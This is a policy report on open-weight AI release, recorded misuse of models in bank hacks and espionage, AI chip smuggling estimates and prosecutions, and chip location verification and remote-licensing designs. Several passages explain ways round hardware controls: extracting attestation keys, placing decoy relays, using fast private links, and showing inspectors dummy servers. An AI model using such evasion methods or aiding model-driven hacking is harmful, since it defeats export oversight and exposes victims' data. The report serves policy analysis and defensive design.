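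If the same pattern held for hacking, a model comparable to Mythos Preview would be able to run on one gaming card sometime between October 2026 and April 2027. It may well take longer, because hacking is much more demanding. But even with a two-year delay, restricting data-centre chips would limit access to a published model only temporarily.

### Recorded misuse

A capability test shows that a model could help an attacker under laboratory conditions, with testers who want it to succeed. There is much less evidence that anyone has used an open-weight model to cause harm, and the strongest evidence involves images. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation and others, write that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These models are small enough to run on home computers.

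The clearest case involving language models is a series of attacks on South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. In *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, Smalley (2026) reports breaches at seven or more financial institutions and the exposure of personal data from at least 68,000 people, including names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing histories. Officials believe the attacker used Artex, a Chinese program that automatically searches for and exploits weaknesses. President Lee Jae Myung said that people without specialised skills could now easily use AI to hack.

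*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found the attacker had used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, along with xAI's Grok 4.6, in separate sessions of Claude Code. Claude Code is Anthropic's program for running AI agents, and users can connect it to other companies' models, so its presence doesn't mean that a Claude model was used for the hacking. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money.

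The breaches are certain, but the list of models used depends on CrowdStrike's analysis. It is harder to say how much the open weights mattered. DeepSeek and Zhipu also sell online access to their models, and the attacker may have used those services instead of downloading the weights. An attacker who could use Grok might also have managed without the Chinese models, though perhaps at a higher price or with more refusals.

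A second report, from the security company Deepwatch, describes a spying campaign against government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. The operators used DeepSeek V4 Pro to plan and Claude Code to carry out commands. Deepwatch attributes the campaign "with high confidence" to suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers. Such hackers would presumably have had other tools even if DeepSeek had never published its weights.

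Some researchers think warnings about open models go further than the evidence supports. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out on 6 October that no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports his view that this weakens the case for a ban. Lambert's factual claim was out of date two days later, when the Korea Times published CrowdStrike's findings. His broader point still has some force, because a model that can build attacks by itself had been free to download for weeks and the public record contained one case.

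Most misuse of a downloaded model would leave no record. Without a developer's logs to search, investigators have to start from the damage. They may find stolen data or an attacker's abandoned files, and then try to work out which model was involved. If someone asks a model on a laptop how to grow a pathogen and then gives up, investigators have no evidence to work from.

The known cases are a minimum, and probably not a typical sample. They over-represent careless attackers and crimes whose victims notice. Fraudulent messages may be the most common misuse, and neither the recipient nor the police can usually tell which model wrote them. Misuse of privately held hardwired chips would be hard to trace for the same reason, though an investigator would at least know that the culprit had access to one of a limited number of chips.

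### The argument over open release

In a 2024 report, NTIA examined whether the US government should restrict the publication of model weights. President Biden had requested the report in an executive order, and 332 organisations and individuals sent comments. NTIA assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to that already posed by closed models and other existing technology. It concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future.

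NTIA mainly recommended that the government monitor open models, including how long they take to match closed ones, which CAISI now measures. NTIA also saw a weakness in this approach. Evidence of a serious danger might appear only after developers had built or released a model that posed it, and nobody can take back weights once they are released.

The benefits it listed have since grown. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose publication let independent researchers study the inner workings of a model close to the state of the art. UK AISI's team that studies how models work needs access to weights for some of its research. A company that downloads a model can keep its customers' data private and doesn't have to worry that the supplier will change or discontinue the version it depends on.

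Technology companies made the commercial case for open weights in an open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Its signatories argue that open models create competition among cloud providers and chip makers as well as AI developers, and let customers use a cheap specialised model where they don't need the best one. They also argue that depending on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can't inspect those models. They think defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The letter admits that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace, but argues that prohibition is the wrong response.

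Twenty-five organisations signed the original letter, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. By 2 August, 235 had signed, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. Many signatories have something to gain. For example, Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents those chips out. But Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI also signed, although they mostly sell closed models and would face more competition.

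Events give some support to the argument about defenders. Fasano and colleagues, who are very critical of GLM-5.3's release, accept that its abilities can also help people secure their systems. An Anthropic researcher had the model work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read a visitor's files. A browser maker could also use the model to find and repair such flaws. Whether defenders benefit more than attackers depends on how quickly they install the repairs, and an attacker needs to find only one machine without them.

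Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, by a commentator who calls himself neutral, considers whether governments should act before a disaster. He thinks closed models will stay about six months ahead of open ones, which gives some warning, and that politicians will react quickly once criminals cause serious damage with an open model. He expects hacking to cost billions of dollars, but to provoke a ban long before it brings down the internet. He thinks AI would probably make biological attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and that the first deaths would be enough to change policy. He acknowledges the main objection, which is that such attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that none may occur between those two points to serve as a warning.

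A ban works only on models that developers have not yet published. The model that caused the disaster would stay in circulation, along with every uncensored version of it. This would be tolerable if danger grew gradually, as the essay expects, because the remaining copies would be of weaker models. It might not be tolerable after a jump like the one between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

American politicians have lately worried more about dependence on China than about criminals. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of an investigation that had begun in April. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) describes the investigation's scope, which included where the models come from, how their developers trained them and whether American firms have a good alternative. The investigators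 focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

The chairs found that firms choose the models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. The chairs compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later spent $5 billion helping carriers to replace, but consider AI models worse in one respect because they are harder to trace. An engineer can find and remove a radio on a mobile phone mast, but a model may have gone through several firms under different names, so the company that ends up with it may not know where it came from.

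The comparison is weaker as an argument about dependence. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer or the Chinese government decides, which is the independence the industry letter praises. It would lose access to later versions if they were withheld, though, and the House Homeland Security Committee notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

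The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also include an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This list would help honest companies find out which models they are running, but it would not stop a hacker from using a copy of a model. The chairs want the United States to build its own competitive open-weight models. The developers of those models would have no more control over published copies than DeepSeek or Zhipu has now.

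## What smuggling cases show about controlling chips

Nobody can recall published weights, but a government can try to keep the chips that run them from certain buyers. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. Hardwired model chips are too new to have a record under export controls, so the trade in restricted Nvidia chips is the nearest test of whether anyone can keep a physical AI product from prohibited buyers. The main problem is diversion, in which someone buys a chip legally and passes it on to a prohibited user or country.

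### Estimates of the trade

Chinese AI companies have good reason to want Nvidia's chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, looks at 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two of which were trained on Chinese chips.

Chip smuggling seems to have grown very quickly. CNAS (2023) estimated that only hundreds of restricted chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China in 2023. CNAS's central estimate for 2024 was about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

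There is no official count of smuggled chips, so researchers start from known cases and estimate how many chips those cases miss. CNAS modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small quantities from resellers outside China and send them into the country. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud-computing company abroad, buy in bulk from server makers and re-export part of the purchase. The researchers gave each unknown, such as the number of front companies or the size of an order, a range of plausible values. They then used a computer to pick random values from these ranges many times, and took the spread of the resulting totals as their estimate.

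As a rough check on the scale of smuggling, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip most in demand at the time. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since a seller can claim any stock.

Two later estimates also cover 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) made a new estimate and compared it with those from CNAS and ChinaTalk.

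| Estimate | Period | Central figure (chips) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 | 2023 | Hundreds | Up to low thousands |
| CNAS, 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1,012,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |

Many of the chips from 2025 were newer and faster than the H100. The 466,000 smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate have about as much computing capacity as 660,000 H100s, or roughly a third of all AI computing capacity in China.

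Epoch AI reached this figure by two methods. The first starts from 12 cases in indictments and news reports, involving about 157,000 chips in total. Epoch AI reduces that number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment is the main reason for the wide range. If investigators had found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at 10%. Epoch AI considers both rates possible. Its central value of 25% rests partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

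The second method multiplies the number of dealers inside China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed a range of 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely under the model, but they show how little anyone knows about a typical dealer's sales.

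The two methods give similar central results, equivalent to 530,000 and 700,000 H100s, which is somewhat reassuring. But the published estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figure and Epoch AI took most of its assumptions about dealers from CNAS. Two companies also account for almost 90% of the computing capacity on Epoch AI's list of cases, and no court has yet established how many chips either of them diverted.

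Trade statistics provide a separate check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the average price in the largest American case. Countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, but this gap is large, and it covers only one route.

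These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. American rules generally permitted such rentals until November 2026.

### Cases in American courts

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the largest prosecution. The defendants are a co-founder of an American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker, and the charges against them became public in March 2026. Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. They allege that many of the servers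 went from the United States to Taiwan, then to the buyer's country and finally to China, and that at least $510 million worth reached China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion paid for about 80,000 chips.

According to prosecutors, the group hid the trade with false paperwork and showed inspectors stand-in equipment. The manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025, and the Commerce Department inspected it that December. The department had also put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the charges became public. Investigators obtained camera footage of the preparations for the inspection and messages about quantities and destinations.

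The broker pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The manufacturer is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer, which is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while the manager remains at large.

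Six days after announcing those charges, the Justice Department announced a case that the House China committee called a "wake-up call". Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026), which quotes the phrase, puts the order at 600 chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a larger order, worth about $170 million, for 750 servers, 600 of which contained restricted chips. At the typical eight chips per server, those 600 servers would hold 4,800 chips.

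Prosecutors allege that in October 2023 one of three defendants ordered servers in the name of a Thai company, certified that they weren't going to China and later paid more than $20 million towards the price. During a compliance review, he asked the seller to copy his two partners on emails. The seller noticed that one partner's company was in China and that nobody from the Thai company was included. The chipmaker then tried to verify the Thai buyer and couldn't, and the sale fell through. A second attempt, for 500 servers in the name of another Thai company, also failed, and none of the servers reached China. Prosecutors didn't charge the three defendants until two years later, in March 2026, and the charges are still unproven.

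A Houston smuggling case announced in December 2025 involved Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reports that two businessmen were in custody, and EconoTimes describes a US warehouse that allegedly relabelled the goods before export. Epoch AI attributes 1,776 chips to one company in the case, Hao Global, whose plea deal indicates that they reached China. On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would allow H200 exports to China in return for 25% of the sales revenue, so exporting one of the two models there was about to become legal.

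The smallest of these cases, in Tampa, involved 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The buyer on paper was a property company that prosecutors say had never completed a property deal. In one of the newest cases, reported in Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company.

Other countries have begun to prosecute too. In August 2026 Taiwan charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, according to PBS NewsHour's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China, 50 through Indonesia, eight through Japan and Hong Kong, and 16 directly. The other 56 never left Taiwan. One of the accused is an Nvidia manager who allegedly authorised the chips' release, so a manufacturer's checks also depend on the honesty of its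 own staff.

### Nvidia's denials and admission

Nvidia long denied that its chips were being smuggled. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," as quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites mid-2024 interviews by journalists at The Information with people from eight smuggling networks. Each network provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million. Later that year, the Financial Times used sales contracts and company documents to trace $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that had entered China in three months, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

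After the Thai case became public, Nvidia told CRN that its checks had worked well and that the would-be smugglers had received no chips from the company (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). This was fair about that order, but the buyer in the $2.5 billion case had received its servers.

Huang changed his position at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips and had obeyed the export rules. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports his explanation that chips pass through many companies and go astray somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer".

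Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia had located only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. The remaining roughly 50,000 may not all have gone to China. Huang told senators that customers often keep chips in boxes for weeks or months before installing them, and Epoch AI thinks it possible that Megaspeed diverted none. But Huang also said that Megaspeed had not let Nvidia look in all the boxes. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is also investigating the company.

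Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, reportedly in June 2025. This didn't cut off its supply, because Megaspeed could still buy from other Nvidia customers. It imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the ban (Stanciuc, 2026). A manufacturer can refuse to sell to a customer, but it has little control over who gets a chip after the first sale.

In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) considers the most important question at the hearings to be how many chips were diverted, and Huang didn't answer it. McGuire also sees the affair as a warning against leaving private companies to enforce export controls.

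### What the controls achieved

Smuggling made restricted chips more expensive. In one of Epoch AI's cases, servers listed at about $50 million sold for $103 million, and in another, servers listed at $180 million sold for $230 million. Smugglers also need a lot of money up front, such as the $20 million payment in the Thai case. They need a warehouse, a shipper and a company that looks like a real customer, and any of these can attract attention.

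Every stage also produces records, whereas passing a weight file to a friend leaves no comparable trail. The American cases rest on purchase orders, signed certificates, emails and messages. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) used procurement documents to identify restricted Chinese buyers. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier sales.

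Inspectors can count chips, but the New York case shows how they can be fooled. An August 2025 audit recorded 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reports, but prosecutors say the inspectors were looking at dummies and the real servers had gone to China. Inspectors need to know that a machine is genuine and still working, which is one reason for proposals such as the Chip Security Act to require electronic verification of chips' locations.

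Enforcement has also been slow and short of money. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, had about $55 million a year for this work, while CNAS estimates that the smugglers in just three reported cases made about $140 million in profit. A conviction years later may deter other smugglers, but it doesn't recover chips already running in a Chinese data centre.

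Even so, the controls have probably left China with far fewer chips than it would otherwise have bought. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's. That would give China about 9% of the world total, including smuggled chips. Chinese buyers would probably not have paid such large premiums if they could easily have bought enough chips legally.

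### Applying the record to hardwired chips

If hardwired chips leaked at the same rate, 3%, an order of 300,000 would lose 9,000 chips to smuggling. A model that fits on one chip would then have at most 9,000 unauthorised owners, compared with three million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b. If the model needed 30 chips, the smuggled chips would make at most 300 complete copies. Even with smuggling on this scale, selling a model only on chips would make it much scarcer than publishing it, though one copy is enough for some harms.

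The actual smuggling rate would depend on demand for the chips. GPUs are worth smuggling because they are flexible, but there is little reason to smuggle an HC1, whose hardwired model is free to download. A chip containing a secret model would attract more interest, and a buyer who wanted to distil the model or extract its weights would need very few chips. Even one smuggled chip could eventually give many people a version of the model, whereas a smuggled GPU adds only one GPU to its new owner's supply.

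Sales to consumers would remove most of the checks that stopped the Thai order. A company will investigate a new customer before it ships servers worth $170 million, but a shop won't do the same for a device costing a few hundred dollars. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certifying chip distributors and requiring them to use approved shipping companies. These rules might work for servers, which relatively few firms handle, but would be hard to extend to every electronics shop and second-hand market.

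Existing rules of thumb may also set the threshold for checks too high. According to Taiwanese prosecutors, a customer who buys more than eight high-end AI servers must receive an on-site visit. If a seller applied the same limit to Taalas servers, a customer could buy eight, which hold 80 HC1 cards in total, without a visit. Together they could generate about 117 billion tokens a day.

Small consignments are harder to stop. Epoch AI's list includes a student with six chips, and reporters found many Chinese dealers who sold a few dozen a month. Seizing some of these consignments matters much more to a company that wants 10,000 GPUs for training, because every loss makes its cluster smaller, than to someone who needs one chip. In the Taiwanese case, 43% of the servers failed to reach China. If each attempt to import a single hardwired chip had the same chance of failure, two attempts would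 succeed at least once about 81% of the time and three attempts about 92%, provided an earlier failure didn't lead to an arrest.

The experience with GPUs applies more directly to hardwired chips in large servers, where AMD's plans suggest Taalas's technology will go. These servers would be expensive, and a maker could check each buyer and keep a list of installed machines. The maker would also need to know who uses the servers, since a dishonest cloud company could sell access to customers abroad without moving any hardware.

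A hardwired chip also becomes outdated as newer models come out, because it can run only the model built into it, while a GPU smuggled in 2024 can run models from 2026. In recent comparisons, open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four to eight months, so a stolen chip with a secret model might offer little that people couldn't download a year later. The New York scheme allegedly began in October 2023 and was most active in 2025, when a hardwired chip from the first shipments would have been badly out of date.

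This makes a stockpile of such chips less attractive to a company that wants to compete with the leading developers, and it gives smugglers less time to find a buyer. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen, for example, can still do so when better models are available, and by then an outdated chip may be cheap enough for many more people to buy.

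## Chip tracking and on-chip restrictions: prototypes and trials

Inspectors in the largest American chip-smuggling case allegedly counted dummy servers, because they could check only what the buyer showed them. Electronic checks could supplement such inspections. Location verification tests whether a chip is where its owner says it is. A stricter approach would make a chip stop working unless someone kept renewing its permission. Researchers have tested parts of location verification on rented GPUs, and Nvidia has released optional monitoring software for its customers, but the strictest designs have not been built.

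### Registers, inspections and certificates

The simplest tool is a register of serial numbers that records who owns each chip and where it should be. A register can't locate a chip, but inspectors need one to check whether a data centre holds the chips it should. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already learns quantities and buyers' names from licence applications and export filings. Those records show what exporters have shipped, but they don't show which chips are in a data centre today.

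In an on-site inventory, inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the register. After the dummy-server case, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors also check that the machines run and look for tampered labels. They rate these visits as highly effective but expensive, and would reserve them for risky exports. A live video tour costs less, but staff could fake the video with AI, so the inspector should make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to open a particular rack.

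They also propose a test that export officials don't yet use. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or consulate. A chip already in China would probably arrive late or not at all. The burden on honest owners would be small, since they already replace faulty chips. Staff at one American supercomputing centre with 1,056 Nvidia GPUs replaced about 0.45% a year.

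Random requests are good at catching diversion on a large scale. If an owner has diverted a share *p* of its chips, the chance that *n* requests include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Twenty requests would catch the owner about 88% of the time if a tenth of the chips were missing, but about 2% of the time if one chip in a thousand were missing.

Owners can also certify periodically that they still have all their chips. This suits an American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad, because it has a reputation to lose and is subject to American courts. A certificate from an unknown reseller, like the allegedly false one in the Thai case, is much less reliable.

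### Measuring distance with the speed of light

A signal-delay check doesn't rely on the owner's word. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Suppose the chip is *d* kilometres away and the reply arrives after *T* milliseconds. The signal has travelled at least 2*d*, there and back, and it can't have gone faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Writing *c* for that speed:

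2*d* ≤ *c* × *T*, so *d* ≤ *c* × *T* / 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore places the chip within 300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 km of the landmark. The chip may be much closer, because *T* also includes router delays and the time the chip takes to compose its reply. Each landmark gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be inside all of them.

Light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so if the signal went by fibre, the same reply puts the chip within 1,000 km. This limit is tighter but less certain, because an owner with a radio or laser link could reply in the same time from farther away.

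The signal speed assumed in the calculation can decide whether a chip's location is verified. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the example of a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka. The signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so at fibre speed the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. At the full speed of light, the limit is about 1,400 km, which just reaches Shanghai. IAPS's experiments with real network times suggest that the stricter speed-of-light calculation might fail to clear more than half of legitimate chips. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem in this example, because a reply within one millisecond would put the chip within 150 km even at the speed of light.

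In IAPS's second example, a Japanese company has secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The signal now takes 24.24 milliseconds each way, so the chip could be up to 4,848 km away. The owner has therefore failed to show that the chip is outside China, and someone should investigate. The delay doesn't prove that the chip is in China, because a bad connection in Tokyo could cause the same delay.

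### Why the chip needs a secret key

Timing alone shows only that some machine near the landmark answered. A smuggler could send the chip to Shanghai and leave a cheap computer in Tokyo to reply for it. To prevent this, the landmark sends a random number it has never used before, so a recorded reply would fail. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the landmark checks the signature against the register. The computer in Tokyo could forward the number to Shanghai for signing, but the landmark would detect the extra delay.

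All this depends on the key staying secret. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips contain keys that let them prove their identity, a process called attestation. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that Nvidia didn't design this system to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip in a laboratory. An attacker might extract the key with an ion beam or a laser microscope and put it in a decoy, so that the real chip could be moved anywhere.

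### Network delay and cheating

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. In IAPS's measurements, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. At fibre speed, a signal could travel 35,600 km each way in 356 milliseconds. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that slow would not narrow down a chip's location.

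*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says the method can usually locate a chip only to within a country, although a landmark close to the chip can make it much more precise. *AI Compute Governance*, which describes exercises with the method, suggests reducing false alarms by also sending an ordinary signal to the data centre where the chip should be, at about the same time as the signal to the chip. Signing takes the chip under a millisecond, so the two delays should nearly match if the chip is there. This works only if the verifier trusts the machine that answers the ordinary signal, because an owner who controlled it could slow both replies by the same amount.

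Delaying a reply is the easiest way to cheat, but it doesn't help an owner who has to prove that a chip is outside China. A slower reply widens the circle of possible locations, and the chip passes only if the whole circle avoids China. Speeding up a reply is harder. A private fibre line avoids most detours, and IAPS estimates that one between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdańsk in Poland, about 100 km apart, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. To rule out Kaliningrad whatever link the owner used, a landmark in Gdańsk would have to accept only replies that arrived within about 0.67 milliseconds. Few ordinary connections are that fast unless the landmark is in or near the chip's data centre.

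An attacker could also break into the landmarks. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of them could shift a target's apparent position by about 700 km.

The check works only on a chip that is switched on. Avellar and Grunewald note that it gives little information while chips are in transit or storage. Officials couldn't use it to distinguish a switched-off smuggled chip from one that an honest customer had left in its box for months. They would need to set a deadline for installation or visit the warehouse.

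### Trials on real chips

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the delay check has worked on Nvidia H100s. They don't say who developed it, how many chips it used, or how large the errors were, so the prototype shows only that an H100 can take part in such a check.

There are better figures for other chips. For *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), Alpay and Alpay rented GPUs as ordinary customers and timed connections to them from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices. For a B200, one of Nvidia's newer chips, 169 devices got a reply. The researchers discarded one result because it was physically impossible for the device's registered position. Measurements from the other 168 placed the B200 within 44 km of the data centre the provider named and ruled out all 11 false locations in the test. The nearest device got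 a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which at fibre speed means the chip was at most 79 km from it.

Precision depended on having a measuring device nearby. The test placed an older V100 within 270 km of its stated site and again ruled out all 11 false locations. For a machine in Bulgaria, the researchers used a sparser set of landmarks, and the best limit was 3,168 km. They could exclude New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik.

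These results are encouraging for a cooperative data centre, but the trial covered only a few machines and nobody was trying to hide one. For the B200, the reply also came from a network port on the host computer rather than from the GPU, so the timing located the server. To tie the GPU to that server, Alpay and Alpay rely on a fingerprint, a pattern of tiny differences in how quickly each part of a chip reaches its memory. They used it to tell two chips apart perfectly, but the chips were different products.

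Tee and Happel tested fingerprints on 24 Nvidia H200 chips rented through a cloud marketplace. Their program makes many parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies slightly from chip to chip because of small manufacturing differences. The program also takes a starting number that changes the race, so an owner can't replay an old result. In 480 runs, the researchers matched a single new fingerprint to the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they used the better of two runs, they were right every time.

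This trial tested a chip's identity but not its location. Combining the two tests would be difficult because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and an owner who found a way to run the program 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 km of fibre. Tee and Happel acknowledge this weakness, and they haven't yet tested whether a fingerprint survives transport or a change of temperature.

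Nvidia originally built its own software to help data centres monitor the health of their chips. According to *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, a December 2025 Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official described the result as "on par with what other internet-based services can provide", which is too vague for an export inspector to rely on.

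Nvidia released the software, Fleet Intelligence, in May 2026. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* reports that it is free and that outsiders can inspect the code that customers install. Attestation works only on the Blackwell generation and later, according to Nvidia's installation instructions. The H100 and H200 belong to the earlier Hopper generation, so the software can monitor them but can't get the same proof of identity. Installation is voluntary, and a smuggler has no reason to install the software. It would be more useful for enforcement if exporters made it a condition of sale, because an owner who stopped reporting would then be in breach of contract.

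None of these tests involved a determined opponent. In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology, describes plans for tests that would. A government-funded institute would try to fake attestations, reroute traffic and tamper with the hardware, following a test plan that Lucid wouldn't see in advance. The partners would publish failures as well as successes.

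### Chips that need permission to keep working

Location verification can show an official that a chip is probably not where it should be, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a stronger design called offline licensing. The chip needs a digital licence to do a fixed amount of work, and it measures how much it has done. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner gets a new one. The chip doesn't need a permanent connection, because the owner can get the licence on another machine.

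CNAS notes that some companies already sell operating licences that let them turn off certain chip features remotely. That is much easier than locking an AI chip so that an owner with a laboratory cannot unlock it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against tampering among the problems that still need research.

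Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes to make tampering harder by repeating the lock thousands of times across the chip. Each copy, or security block, controls some small but essential function, such as sending data in the right direction. It works as follows:

1. When the chip starts, each block has an allowance of zero and blocks its part of the work.
2. The block generates a random number, which the owner sends to whoever authorises use of the chip.
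3. The authoriser signs the number with a private key and sends it back as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left.

The chip stops when it does not receive permission to keep running, so nobody has to send an "off" signal, which would never reach a chip in a shielded room.

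Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. The chip holds no secret key to steal, because checking a signature takes only a public key. The most valuable target is therefore the authoriser's private key. Anyone who stole it could license every chip, and if every copy were lost, all the chips would stop. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign each licence.

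Nobody has manufactured this design. Petrie estimates its size and analyzes possible attacks, but reports no tests. Petrie's earlier, simpler version would use the security hardware already in current chips. It could be ready sooner, but an attacker would have to defeat only one security mechanism.

### The Chip Security Act

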